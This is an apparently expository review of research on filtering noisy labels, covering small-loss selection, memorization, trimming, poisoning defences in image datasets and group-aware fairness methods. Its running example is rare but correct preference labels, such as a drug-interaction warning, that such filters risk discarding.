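Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, worked out a condition under which small-loss selection succeeds. They describe label noise with a table that has a row for each true class and a column for each label. Each entry is the chance that an example of that class receives that label. The correct label's entry must be the largest in both its row and its column. For example, annotators must label an insult "insult" more often than anything else, and they must be more likely to give that label to an insult than to an example of any other class.

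The invented table below meets the condition. Annotators sort replies into three classes, and the loss for each combination is in brackets.

| True class | Labelled "harmless" | Labelled "insult" | Labelled "threat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 96% (0.04) | 3% (3.51) | 1% (4.61) |
| Insult | 46% (0.78) | 52% (0.65) | 2% (3.91) |
| Threat | 25% (1.39) | 35% (1.05) | 40% (0.92) |

The losses are for an ideal network, which has reached the lowest possible expected loss on the noisy data. Gui and colleagues prove that such a network predicts each label with the same probability that annotators assign it. For a real threat, it gives the label "threat" a probability of 0.40, so the loss for that label is −log 0.40, or 0.92. Their main theorem is that, among examples with the same recorded label, correctly labeled examples have a lower loss than mislabeled ones, as each column shows.

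The theorem doesn't extend to examples with different labels. A correctly labelled threat has a loss of 0.92, while an insult wrongly labelled harmless has a loss of 0.78. A single cut-off at 0.85 would discard every correct "threat" label and keep every wrong "harmless" label. Gui and colleagues found that losses also differed between classes in CIFAR-10, especially when the label errors were realistic, such as confusing cats with dogs. They recommend ranking examples only against others with the same recorded label. When they broke the condition by moving half or more of each class's labels to one other class, many wrong labels had a lower loss than correct ones.

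A preference pair can be labelled in only two ways, with either the first or the second answer as the better one. So if the condition holds, the ideal network gives every correct label a probability above one half and every wrong label a probability below it, and a loss cut-off of 0.69 would separate them perfectly. But the proof makes two further assumptions that rare corrections are likely to violate.

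One assumption behind small-loss selection is that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, not on the content. Suppose annotators get 60% of the pairs about drug interactions wrong. The ideal network would then give the correct warnings a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 0.92, while the wrong choices would have a loss of 0.51. Small-loss selection would keep the mistakes and discard the warnings, even if annotators were right about nearly everything else.

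The other requirement is that the real network must be close to the ideal one. Gui and colleagues prove that the ordering still holds if the network's probabilities are off by less than half the gap between the ideal probabilities for the right and the wrong example. Suppose 90% of annotators would choose the methotrexate warning. The ideal probabilities are then 0.9 and 0.1, so the network must be off by less than 0.4. A model that gives the warning a probability of 0.12 is off by 0.78. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the requirement usually holds for only part of the data. They also trained networks on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of a noisy dataset, and the gap between correct and wrong labels widened as the data grew. A model that has seen five pairs on a topic is like one trained on a very small dataset, however many pairs it has seen on other topics.

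### Why an isolated example can be worth fitting

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that rare examples are often useful. If so, a method that ignores high-loss examples can lose useful information when it discards the rare ones among them. Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many small types, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. In a "long-tailed" dataset, a few types are common and a great many are rare, so a large share of the examples are the only ones of their type.

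Such an example may come from a type that will turn up again about once in every n cases, where n is the size of the dataset. It may also be an outlier that will practically never recur. Nobody can tell which from a single example. If the model ignores it and the type does recur, the model is likely to get the whole type wrong, whereas fitting an outlier costs almost nothing. The best policy is therefore to fit both. Feldman proves a bound on the cost of doing otherwise:

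expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × number of one-off examples that the model gets wrong

Here τ is the average share of future cases that belong to any one type seen exactly once in the dataset. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, where the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Each type seen once then accounts for only about one future case in 106,000 on average, but there are about 8,500 such types, and their examples make up about 17% of the dataset. With ten equally common classes, a learner that doesn't fit these examples makes about 7 percentage points more errors than the best possible learner, whose error rate is about 15%.

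The argument can still hold when some labels are wrong. If nothing else in the data helps determine an example's label, the recorded label is still the best guess as long as it is more likely to be right than any alternative. Ignoring the label does less harm as that advantage shrinks. If the dataset has many other examples of the same type, they show what the right label is, and fitting a wrong one can do harm.

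This gives a reason to treat the dog's Christmas present and the methotrexate warning differently, although both have a loss of 2.13. Thousands of other pairs show that a useful suggestion beats a useless one, so the model can safely ignore the dog label. Whether it should ignore the drug warning depends on what counts as the same type. If questions about methotrexate with trimethoprim are their own type, the warning is the only evidence about that type, and the model should fit it. If they are grouped with other medical questions, thousands of pairs that favour direct answers seem to contradict the warning. The loss reflects the grouping the model has learned, which may be wrong.

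Feldman's bound also counts all mistakes equally. A dangerous prescription adds as much to the error rate as a misidentified sparrow, so the bound understates what an oversight team could lose.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on photographs. They define a model as memorizing an example to the extent that it predicts the recorded label when the example is in the training data and fails when it isn't. To estimate this, they trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained on an image with those that weren't. The most heavily memorized images were a mix of unusual and mislabelled ones. In ImageNet, a large photograph collection, about 32% of the images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing those images lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random (3.4 percentage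 points versus 2.6), even though some of the high-scoring images were mislabelled.

They also looked for single training images that helped the model classify particular test images. In CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, they found 888 such test images, 774 of which depended on only one training image. Removing the helpful training images lowered accuracy on those 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%, but lowered overall accuracy only from 76.1% to 73.5%. Some of the helpful images were near-duplicates of test images, which exaggerates the benefit. But more than 80% of the links were weaker, between images that looked very similar but mostly came from different sets of photographs.

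*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites its results as support. The survey also warns that it is unclear how far the proofs apply to more typical datasets, and that memorization can hurt when many labels are wrong. Both concerns apply to preference data, which contains many rare topics but also a large share of labels that a second rater would reverse.

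### A filter that looks excellent

A filter can work well by the usual measures and still discard most rare corrections. In an invented dataset of 10,000 labels, 1,000 are errors, 100 are rare corrections and 8,900 are ordinary correct labels. A filter flags 90% of the errors, 80% of the rare corrections and 2% of the ordinary labels, and the team deletes everything it flags.

| Kind of label | Before | Removed | Left |
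|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Rare corrections | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Ordinary correct labels | 8,900 | 178 | 8,722 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,158 | 8,842 |

The error rate falls from 10% to 1.1%. About 78% of the deleted labels were errors, and the dataset keeps 97% of its correct labels. But a rare correction was 40 times as likely to be deleted as an ordinary correct label, and only 20 of the 100 rare corrections are left. The other 80 make up 7% of the deleted labels, so someone who checked 50 deleted labels at random would expect to see three or four rare corrections.

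Average accuracy may not reveal that cleaning the training data has made a model worse on rare cases. Suppose rare cases make up 1% of the test questions. If cleaning raises accuracy on the other 99% by one percentage point and lowers accuracy on the rare cases by 70 points, overall accuracy still rises by about 0.3 points.

*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) also shows that a signal that helps find errors can flag useful examples. The researchers gave a random wrong label to 10% of the images in several datasets and tested which signals revealed the errors. One signal, learning time, was how late in training a network began to classify an image consistently according to its recorded label. On CIFAR-10, it ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one 74% of the time. A related measure, the number of training rounds in which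 the network's prediction matched the label, did so 90% of the time. But removing the slowest-learned images reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so many of these images must have been useful.

Maini and colleagues then tried forgetting time as a signal. They trained a network on half the data, continued training it on the other half, and recorded when it forgot each image from the first half. It forgot wrong labels quickly, because the second half contained many correctly labelled images of the same kind. It forgot rare images slowly, because little in the second half contradicted them. On CIFAR-10, forgetting time ranked wrong labels as more suspicious 94% of the time. Removing the images forgotten first improved accuracy when there were wrong labels, and did less harm than random removal when there were none. The method also worked on film reviews with BERT, an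 early language model. All ten of the quickly forgotten sentences they list had wrong labels, including "Lacks depth", which was labelled positive.

In these tests, then, forgetting separates mistakes from rare truths better than slow learning does. The advantage may not carry over to the drug warning. In the theory behind the method, rare examples have nothing in common with the rest of the data, so further training barely affects them. But a second batch of preference data would contain thousands more pairs in which a direct answer won, and these could erase the warning as quickly as they would erase a mistake. In Maini and colleagues' main test of rare groups, even the smallest type had 32 images across the two halves, so the network usually saw further examples of each type in the second half. They also prove in their simplified setting that a network trained for long enough on data without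 a rare type forgets that type too.

### Amplifying rare examples, and deleting them

Some methods give high-loss examples more weight because they may come from a neglected group. Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2024), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested both approaches on data that contained rare groups and planted errors.

They used two collections of images in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of land and water birds, mostly on matching backgrounds. Water birds on land make up only 1.2% of the images, and land birds on water 3.8%. CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, to be classified as blond or not. Blond men make up 0.9%. In 1% or 2% of each training set, the team planted errors designed to make the final model fail in ways an attacker might want. They trained a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet and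 ran each experiment three times.

Just Train Twice (JTT) tries to help rare groups without anyone having to label them. It first trains a deliberately limited model and notes which training images it gets wrong. It then trains a second model on data that repeats those images, 50 times for CelebA and 100 times for Waterbirds. On CelebA, JTT picked out 96.7% of the blond men, a rare group, and 9.8% of the people in the larger groups. It also picked out 99.9% of the planted errors.

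The final model made the attacker's intended mistake on 97.7% of test images. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues stopped JTT from amplifying the planted errors, this fell to 0.3%. Accuracy on the worst group was almost the same either way, 79.3% and 79.2%, so a team that checked only group accuracy would not have noticed the difference. On Waterbirds, amplification raised the attacker's success from 0.5% to 20.4%. A different method, GEORGE, looks for small clusters in a network's internal representation of the images and gives them extra weight. It raised the attacker's success from 0.4% to 15.8%.

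The team then tested EPIc, a defence that repeatedly removes images whose effect on the model is unlike that of any others. It removed nearly all the planted errors, but it removed the rarest group at a similar rate. To measure the harm, they compared the normal defence with a version that never removed images from the rare groups. On a tenth of CelebA, with about 150 blond men, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with the normal defence and 54.8% with the modified version. Overall accuracy was 94.0% with the normal defence and 93.9% with the modified one. The attacker's success rate stayed below 1% in both, so keeping the rare groups barely weakened the protection.

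The 14-point drop is the largest they measured. On Waterbirds, the drops ranged from 3.2 to 6.7 points, and results varied enough between runs that the smaller differences could be due to chance. The drop on CelebA also shrank as the dataset grew, to 9.2 points with a fifth of the photographs, 3.9 with half and 2.3 with all of them. The share of blond men hardly changed, but their number rose to more than a thousand. This suggests that deletion does the most harm when a group is small in absolute number, as a group of five pairs about methotrexate would be.

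Defences that never look at individual examples can have the same problem. In federated learning, many users train copies of a model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server. One defence takes the median of the users' changes, so that a few malicious users can't move the model far. In a simulation with 100 users, this defence lowered worst-group accuracy by 23.7 points, while overall accuracy rose slightly.

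Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also tried to combine the two approaches on Waterbirds. EPIc first marked suspected errors, and JTT then amplified only the difficult images that EPIc had not marked. They varied how long EPIc kept marking images.

| Images barred from amplification | Worst-group accuracy | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 20.4% |
| Those marked in a short EPIc run | 76.5% | 14.8% |
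| Those marked in a medium run | 73.4% | 6.7% |
| Those marked in a long run | 42.3% | 0.9% |
| Only the planted errors | 81.4% | 0.5% |

The last row required knowing exactly which images were planted. It shows that the task itself doesn't force a team to choose between protecting the rare group and stopping the attack. EPIc couldn't distinguish water birds on land from planted images, so the longer it ran, the more of these birds it excluded along with the planted images.

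### What the theorem implies for trimming

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also give a proof, which they present as showing that loss-based rules can't separate planted errors from rare groups. It covers a task with two classes and errors that someone made by reversing labels in the group that the model has learned best. If the model gives correct labels in that group an average probability of a, it gives the reversed labels an average of 1 − a. If it gives correct labels in the rare group an average probability of r, the errors look more surprising than the rare truths when

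1 − a < r, which is the same as a + r > 1

The proof assumes this, on the grounds that realistic attackers can plant only a few errors. With a = 0.95 and r = 0.30, for example, the errors have an average probability of 0.05 and a higher loss than the rare truths. A second step extends the result from averages to individual examples, as long as the probabilities within each group vary little.

This is a problem for JTT, because any rule that amplifies high-loss examples will amplify the errors before it reaches the rare group. But trimming also starts with the highest-loss examples, so under the same assumptions it would remove the errors first. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are planted errors, 100 are rare truths, and the loss ranks all the errors first and all the rare truths next. Trimming 1% of the data would then remove every error and no rare truths, but trimming 2% would remove both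 groups completely. Trimming too much is a real danger, since Shen and Sanghavi's guarantee for trimming requires removing more examples than there are errors. Even so, the theorem does not show that the loss contains too little information to separate the two groups. It also can't explain the CelebA result, because EPIc removes isolated examples rather than high-loss ones.

The theorem's assumptions often fail in practice, which makes trimming more dangerous than the theorem suggests. Tired or poorly informed annotators make more mistakes on difficult examples, whereas an attacker may plant errors among the easiest ones. Feldman notes that in most benchmark datasets only relatively unusual examples have wrong labels. If the model gives correct labels on a difficult topic an average probability of 0.6, a wrong label there gets about 0.4. A rare truth with a probability of 0.30 has a higher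 loss than that wrong label, so trimming would remove the rare truth first. CelebA probably has the same problem. Without planted errors, the average loss was 0.07 for men who weren't blond, 0.79 for blond women and 1.90 for blond men. A wrong label on a blond woman would therefore probably have a lower loss than a correct label on a blond man.

The requirement that each group vary little is also strict. The proof guarantees the ordering in at least 90% of comparisons between an error and a rare truth only if the standard deviation in each group is at most about 12% of the gap between the groups' averages. With averages of 0.05 and 0.30, the limit is 0.03, so most of the rare examples would need a probability between about 0.27 and 0.33. Rare groups usually vary more than that. For example, one blond man may have long hair and resemble the blond women in the data, while another may be standing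 in shadow and look unlike anyone else in it.

The step from a to 1 − a also fails once a network begins to memorize. A large network can learn to give high probability to the assigned labels of both a correctly labelled image and a wrongly labelled near-copy, and the losses then depend on how closely it has fitted each one. The step also requires the errors to be ordinary examples with reversed labels, but two of the three kinds of planted error in the experiments involved altered images.

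The condition a + r > 1 can still serve as a rough test for preference data. The probabilities for the dog presents and the methotrexate warning are 0.88 and 0.12, which add up to exactly 1, so the result is a tie. The more extreme warning has a probability of 0.05, so trimming would remove the accidental click before that warning only if the model gave the right answer to the everyday question a probability above 0.95.

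## Do small groups lose out, and do group-aware rules prevent it?

Researchers could see the harm to blond men in CelebA only because the dataset labels every photograph by sex and hair colour. With such labels, they can measure how much a robust method harms each group and write rules that treat the groups separately. Nearly all the evidence comes from image and tabular classifiers.

### Trimming on COMPAS

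Roh and colleagues tested trimming on COMPAS, a dataset of 5,278 criminal defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica. The classifier predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Label and gender divide the records into four groups. The smallest group had the highest average loss in every pass through the data, so trimming at any stage of training would remove a larger share of that group than of any other.

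They used two measures of unfairness:

demographic parity gap = largest |P(predicted yes, given group) − P(predicted yes)|

equalized odds gap = largest |P(predicted yes, given group and true label) − P(predicted yes, given true label)|

Suppose the model predicts reoffending for 40% of all defendants, 42% of men and 30% of women. The demographic parity gap is then 0.10, the difference between the rate for women and the overall rate. The equalized odds gap makes the same comparison separately for people who did reoffend and people who didn't. The two gaps can differ. If men in the data reoffend more often than women, a model that is always right has an equalized odds gap of zero but a demographic parity gap above zero.

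Roh and colleagues flipped labels in the way that hurt accuracy most, and gave the trimming method the share of labels that were clean. With 10% flipped, trimming raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.6% but widened the equalized odds gap from 0.123 to 0.145. The demographic parity gap barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.094. They conclude that fairness worsened on both measures as they varied the noise.

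This is fairly weak evidence. The ordinary model was no better than chance, and its equalized odds gap varied between runs by about as much as trimming changed it. In other tests, trimming narrowed both gaps. The equalized odds gap fell from 0.557 to 0.424 on an artificial dataset, and from 0.668 to 0.573 on COMPAS with the flips concentrated in one group. Trimming can evidently help a group when many of its high-loss labels are wrong, and it is likely to do harm when they are mostly correct.

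### Limits for each group

Roh and colleagues' remedy keeps the ranking by loss but limits how much of the selected data any one group can fill. After 100 passes of ordinary training, each further pass works like this:

1. Rank all the examples from lowest to highest loss.
2. Go down the list and accept each example, unless it would break the limit on the total or the limit on its group's share of that label.
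3. Weight the accepted examples so that each group counts for its intended share.
4. Train on them, then compare the groups' losses and slightly raise the intended share of the group that the model fits worse.

Choosing the best set under these limits is a version of the knapsack problem, which is too slow to solve exactly during training, so the method uses this greedy pass instead. The weighting makes up for any shortfall in a group's examples. If a group should supply 30 of 100 examples with a given label but supplies only 20, each of the 20 gets a weight of 30/20, or 1.5.

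The table gives results on COMPAS with 10% of labels flipped. Each fairness measure has its own accuracy column because the team trained a separate model for each one.

| Method | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.3% | 0.123 | 50.3% | 0.093 |
| Trimming | 53.6% | 0.145 | 53.6% | 0.094 |
| Trimming with limits only | 53.1% | 0.152 | 52.9% | 0.058 |
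| Trimming with weights only | 52.0% | 0.110 | 52.0% | 0.073 |
| Trimming with limits and weights | 52.1% | 0.044 | 54.4% | 0.025 |
| FR-Train, with a clean validation set | 62.0% | 0.074 | 60.7% | 0.050 |

Limits and weights together cut both gaps by more than two thirds compared with plain trimming. On the artificial dataset, the weights alone lowered the equalized odds gap from 0.424 to 0.070, and adding the limits only lowered it to 0.064. When the flips targeted one group on COMPAS, the full method reduced the gap from 0.573 under trimming to 0.084.

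A poor model can easily have a small gap, though. A model that gives every defendant the same answer has gaps of zero, and the COMPAS models, at 52% accuracy, were close to useless. FR-Train, an earlier method, did much better because it also learned from a few hundred clean records. When those records had the same share of errors as the training data, its accuracy fell from 62.0% to 50.2%.

### One threshold or several

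The simplest group-aware rule ranks examples only against others of the same kind. Gui and colleagues advise comparing losses within each recorded label, which leads to selecting examples class by class. A team might keep the lowest-loss 90% of the examples labelled "threat" and the lowest-loss 90% of those labelled "insult", so that it can't discard a whole class for being harder than another. This does little for preference pairs, where the label only records whether the first or second answer won. Those pairs have to be grouped by topic or by groups of annotators.

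In an invented set of 1,000 preference pairs, 900 concern everyday questions and 100 concern drug interactions. In each group, one label in ten is wrong. A team removes 100 pairs, either the 100 with the highest loss overall or the tenth of each group with the highest loss.

| Kind of pair | Number | Loss | Removed by one threshold | Removed by a threshold per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, correct | 810 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
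| Everyday, wrong | 90 | 1.9 | 50 | 90 |
| Drugs, correct and familiar | 50 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Drugs, correct but surprising | 40 | 2.1 | 40 | 0 |
| Drugs, wrong | 10 | 2.6 | 10 | 10 |

The single threshold, at a loss of 1.9, removes half of the drug pairs and leaves 40 everyday errors. The two separate thresholds, at 1.9 and 2.6, remove every error and nothing else. Using them only requires marking which pairs concern drugs, not a better model or extra labels.

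The result depends on the groups having equal error rates. If 40 of the 100 drug labels were wrong instead of 10, removing the worst tenth would leave at least 30 errors among the remaining 90. Giving the group more weight would then strengthen the errors along with the warnings. Roh and colleagues' method could make this worse, because it raises the share of whichever group has the higher loss, and wrong labels are one cause of high loss. If only two drug labels were wrong, the same quota would discard at least eight correct ones.

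Separate thresholds for each group also don't help when most annotators are wrong about a topic, because the correct warnings then have the highest losses in their own group.

Someone also has to choose the groups. If the team had marked only "medical questions", the surprising drug warnings would have been grouped with hundreds of easier pairs about colds and sprains, and would probably still have had the highest losses. A "drug interactions" group protects the methotrexate warning, but a team that knew to create it would already have known where to look for the danger.

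In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) use separate thresholds for each group to estimate how noisy its labels are. The thresholds come from confident learning, the method behind Cleanlab. Each threshold is the average probability a model gives a label across the group's examples with that label. Suppose this average for "toxic" is 0.8 for English posts and 0.5 for Swahili posts. A post recorded as harmless with a toxic probability of 0.6 then counts as a likely error if it is in Swahili, but not if it is in English. Counting these likely errors gives an error rate for each group. With only five examples to average, however, a threshold would be unreliable.

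### The same method can help one group and hurt another

Some robust methods harm small groups without removing any data. In *Robust Learning from Noisily Labeled Long-Tailed Data via Fairness Regularizer*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) grouped the 100 types of image in CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes, such as "aquatic mammals", which includes beavers and whales. Their classifiers had to name only the broad class. They made the most common type 100 times as frequent as the rarest, mislabelled 25.6% of the images, and compared the accuracy of robust methods on each type with that of ordinary training.

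Label smoothing improved accuracy on the types that ordinary training already classified fairly well, but on those that ordinary training got right less than half the time, accuracy with smoothing fell almost to zero. Peer loss tended to do the reverse, reducing accuracy on the types that ordinary training handled well. It subtracts the loss on randomly mismatched images and labels, so a model gains little from favouring the common labels. The smoothing result shows the risk of judging a method by its formula alone. In preference training, the formula gives a surprising pair slightly more relative influence than it would have without smoothing, so one would not predict such a collapse from it.

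Wei and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty when the model fits some groups better than others:

total loss = usual loss + λ × sum over groups of |average probability of the group's recorded labels − average over all examples|

They keep λ fixed instead of requiring equality, because a model can reach equality by doing badly on every group. The groups can be assigned automatically. In one version, a clustering program sorts the images into as many groups as there are classes. In another, a pretrained network splits them into a large group and a small one, at a ratio of about five to one.

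The results below are for CIFAR-10 with half the labels randomly wrong and the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest. The test images were clean and evenly divided among the classes.

| Training method | Alone | With penalty, clustered groups | With penalty, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.4% | 45.6% | 46.3% |
| Label smoothing | 31.0% | 43.5% | 44.8% |
| Focal loss, which stresses hard examples | 38.2% | 36.3% | 41.7% |
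| Peer loss | 33.1% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| Logit adjustment, which favours rare classes | 27.3% | 22.4% | 21.9% |

The penalty helped ordinary training and smoothing a great deal, but it made logit adjustment worse. On Clothing1M, a set of about a million clothing photographs with real labelling mistakes, the default setting raised the best accuracy of the six methods tested by only 0.03 to 0.31 percentage points. Small groups also made the penalty unreliable. With 100 clusters and 128 images per training step, each step averaged 1.28 images per cluster, too few to estimate how well the model fitted each cluster.

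The penalty also relies on the recorded labels. Suppose a model always predicts the correct label, but 10% of the recorded labels are wrong in one group and 40% in another. The model will match 90% of the recorded labels in the first group and 60% in the second. The penalty applies to that difference, and the model can reduce it by memorizing errors in the noisier group.

### Replacing the loss with a comparison of neighbours

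In *Learning with Noisy Labels over Imbalanced Subpopulations*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested whether the loss causes the problem. They randomly flipped labels in Waterbirds and CelebA and compared two ways of judging whether a label is clean. One comes from DivideMix, a widely used method that fits two bell curves to the losses and treats the examples in the lower-loss curve as clean. The other finds the images that the network represents most similarly to the example and counts how many share its label. The two training procedures were otherwise the same.

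In both cases, the resulting confidence w determines a blended label, w × recorded label + (1 − w) × model's prediction. The network then trains on the examples in each batch that fit their blended labels worst, which should give more weight to neglected groups. Neither version used group marks to judge the labels. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Data | Labels flipped | Ordinary training | Judged by loss | Judged by neighbours |
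|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 15% | 34.4% | 28.3% | 36.7% |
| CelebA | 20% | 28.9% | 28.9% | 34.4% |
| CelebA | 25% | 30.0% | 31.1% | 41.7% |
| CelebA | 30% | 20.0% | 20.6% | 28.3% |
| Waterbirds | 25% | 48.6% | 55.6% | 70.6% |
| Waterbirds | 30% | 53.0% | 54.7% | 69.3% |
| Waterbirds | 35% | 64.2% | 47.8% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 40% | 48.3% | Training failed | 60.0% |

Judging labels by their loss clearly hurt the worst group in two of the eight settings and gave it little or no help in most of the others. Judging them by their neighbours helped the worst group in all eight. Average accuracy on CelebA stayed between 95% and 96%, so it would not have revealed these differences. The results are noisy. For Waterbirds with 35% of labels flipped, the paper reports 47.8% for the loss-based version in one table and 26.8% in another, apparently for the same set-up.

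Most of the gain came from replacing the loss with neighbours. On Waterbirds with 25% of labels flipped, accuracy on the worst group was 55.6% with the loss alone and 59.8% when a focus on badly fitted examples was added. Using neighbours instead of the loss raised it to 67.6% without that focus and 70.6% with it.

A rare correction needs neighbours on the same topic for this to work. If the method uses 20 neighbours and a dataset has only five pairs about methotrexate, at least 16 of each pair's neighbours must be about something else. Whether those neighbours support the warning depends on what the network treats as similar. If it places the warning near other replies that send the user elsewhere, and most of those replies lost their comparisons, the neighbours will count against the warning.

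### When one group has worse labels

Most of these experiments spread the errors evenly. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) shows how much the placement of errors matters, using 15 tabular datasets and 22 kinds of model. With 30–40% of labels randomly flipped, the average accuracy of CatBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, fell only from 85.1% to 83.6%. The team then flipped about 30% of the labels, mainly in one direction, within a single part of each dataset, such as people in poverty or a racial minority. The gaps between groups widened sharply, although only about 7% of all labels had changed.

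In data on unemployment, accuracy stayed at about 97%, but with logistic regression, the gap between groups in the share of unemployed people the model correctly identified grew from about 0.16 to as much as 0.79. Accuracy is a weak measure here because only about 3.5% of the people in the dataset are unemployed, so a model that always answered "employed" would be right about 96.5% of the time.

Group-aware models did not reliably prevent the damage. Label Group DRO trains for the worst-off group, but some of its gaps in the unemployment data grew by about 0.9. The best fairness-constrained model held fairly steady under biased noise, but its ranking performance on clean data was 24% below CatBoost's. Jackson and colleagues also found that constraints helped only when they covered the attribute whose labels were corrupted. Otherwise the unfairness persisted, and in one test the equalized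 odds gap for a racial minority rose by 40%. A rule that protects topics could fail in the same way if the errors vary with the annotators' backgrounds.

Enforcing equality on noisy labels can even damage the group whose labels are clean. Suppose half of each of two groups is truly positive, and in both groups the model flags 90% of the true positives and 10% of the true negatives. If annotators flip 30% of the labels in one group, its recorded positives are 70% real and 30% false. The model flags 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, of those recorded positives, compared with 90% in the clean group. The measured gap is 24 percentage points, although the model performs equally well on both groups. A model that treats the two groups alike can close this gap only by flagging true negatives as often as true positives, which makes it useless.

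Wang and colleagues saw something close to this on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income. They flipped 30% of the labels for women, left the men's labels unchanged and required the model to have equal success rates for both groups. The gap in success rates narrowed from 4.7 to 1.8 percentage points, but the false positive rate for men rose from 46.8% to 84.3%. Accuracy fell from 80.4% to 73.0% for men and from 91.6% to 88.3% for women.

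They also give a formula for the unfairness that remains when a model satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels:

true gap in success rates = |recorded success rate − recorded false-alarm rate| × |difference in the share of positives that annotators miss|

If a model has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 on the recorded labels in both groups, and annotators miss 5% of positives in one group and 35% in the other, the groups' true-positive rates on the true labels would differ by 0.18. The proof assumes that a prediction depends on the true label only through the recorded one. This fits a model that has memorized its labels better than one that has learned the real pattern, so the exact size of the gap is doubtful. Even without that assumption, if labels are less reliable in one group, equal rates on the recorded labels usually mean unequal rates on the true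 ones.

Loss correction that assumes one flip rate for the whole dataset also undercorrects the noisier group. Suppose 40% of the drug-interaction labels are wrong and one answer is always truly better. An ideal model trained without correction would give that answer a probability of 0.60. Correcting for an overall flip rate of 10% would raise this only to 0.625, while correcting for the group's actual rate of 40% would raise it to 1.

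Wang and colleagues therefore corrected for each group's own noise rates. On a COMPAS task with four groups defined by race and gender, training on the corrupted labels gave 53.7% accuracy and a largest gap of 12.9 percentage points between groups. With the true noise rates, the correction raised accuracy to 65.7% and cut the gap to 0.9 points. With estimated rates, accuracy was 58.8% and the gap was 2.5 points. On a credit dataset of only 1,000 people, the same correction widened the gap from 2.7 to 11.8 points, even with the true rates.

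A single cut-off on a model's confidence also means different things in different groups. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi prove in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* that if a given score implies the same chance of a positive recorded label in every group, it generally won't imply the same chance of a positive true label when the groups' noise rates differ. Suppose 66% of the examples with a score of 0.66 are recorded as positive in each of two groups, but 10% of labels are flipped in one group and 30% in the other. The true chance of a positive at that score is then 70% in the first and 90% in the second.

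Zhang and colleagues add a penalty that reduces this difference, but it needs the noise rates for each group. They point out that nobody can estimate those rates from noisy labels without further assumptions or information. For drug interactions, a pharmacist would have to check some of the labels to estimate the rate.

### What no method can guarantee

More data of the same kind does not always solve the problem. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, consider an attacker who can replace a random share α of the examples with anything at all, including false labels and false group marks. The attacker knows the learning method and the rest of the data. If the smaller group makes up a share s of the population, they prove that for any learning method there are cases in which, with a probability of at least one half,

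excess demographic parity gap ≥ α / (2s), up to a maximum of 1

and the model's accuracy is still the best possible. The gap here is the difference between the two groups in how often the model answers yes, and the excess is measured against an equally accurate but fairer model.

With 1% of the data corrupted, the bound is 0.01 when the two groups are equal in size, 0.05 when the smaller group makes up 10% of the data, and 0.5 when it makes up 1%. The bound reaches 1 when the smaller group makes up 0.5%, so the model can give a positive prediction to everyone in one group and no one in the other. The bound holds for any amount of data and any method, including those that clean the data first.

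The proof uses two imaginary populations that differ only in a few rare cases. A different model is fairer for each. The attacker adds fake examples to each population's data so that the rare cases look the same in both datasets. No method can then determine which population the data came from, so whichever model it selects will be wrong for at least one of them.

These bounds describe the worst case, in which an attacker chooses errors to hide a small group, as a tired annotator would not. Konstantinov and Lampert note that a model which gives everybody the same answer is always perfectly fair, though rarely useful. They also show that, with enough data, two natural learning methods come within a constant factor of the bounds, so the bounds are not needlessly pessimistic for this kind of attacker. The bounds depend on the ratio of corrupted data to the small group's share of the dataset.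 Adding carefully checked examples from the small group lowers that ratio, but doubling the dataset in the same proportions does not.

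## Does cleaning preference data remove rare signals from language models?

Unlike CelebA and COMPAS, preference datasets rarely have group labels, and almost none mark which pairs concern a rare danger. Most experiments on language models therefore report only average answer quality. Discarding surprising pairs can work very well by that measure.

### Discarding the hardest half

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a correctly labelled pair can still harm a model that is too weak to learn from it. They define a pair's difficulty as the training step after which the model reliably separates the chosen answer from the rejected one. In 40 training runs with four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, the models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order each time.

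Checking every pair after every step is slow, so their method, Selective DPO, uses a cheaper score:

1. Split the data at random into two halves and train a DPO model on each.
2. Compute the loss of every pair under the model that trained on the other half.
3. Repeat with two new splits and average each pair's three losses.
4. Keep the pairs with the lowest averages, typically half of the data, and train the final model on them from easiest to hardest.

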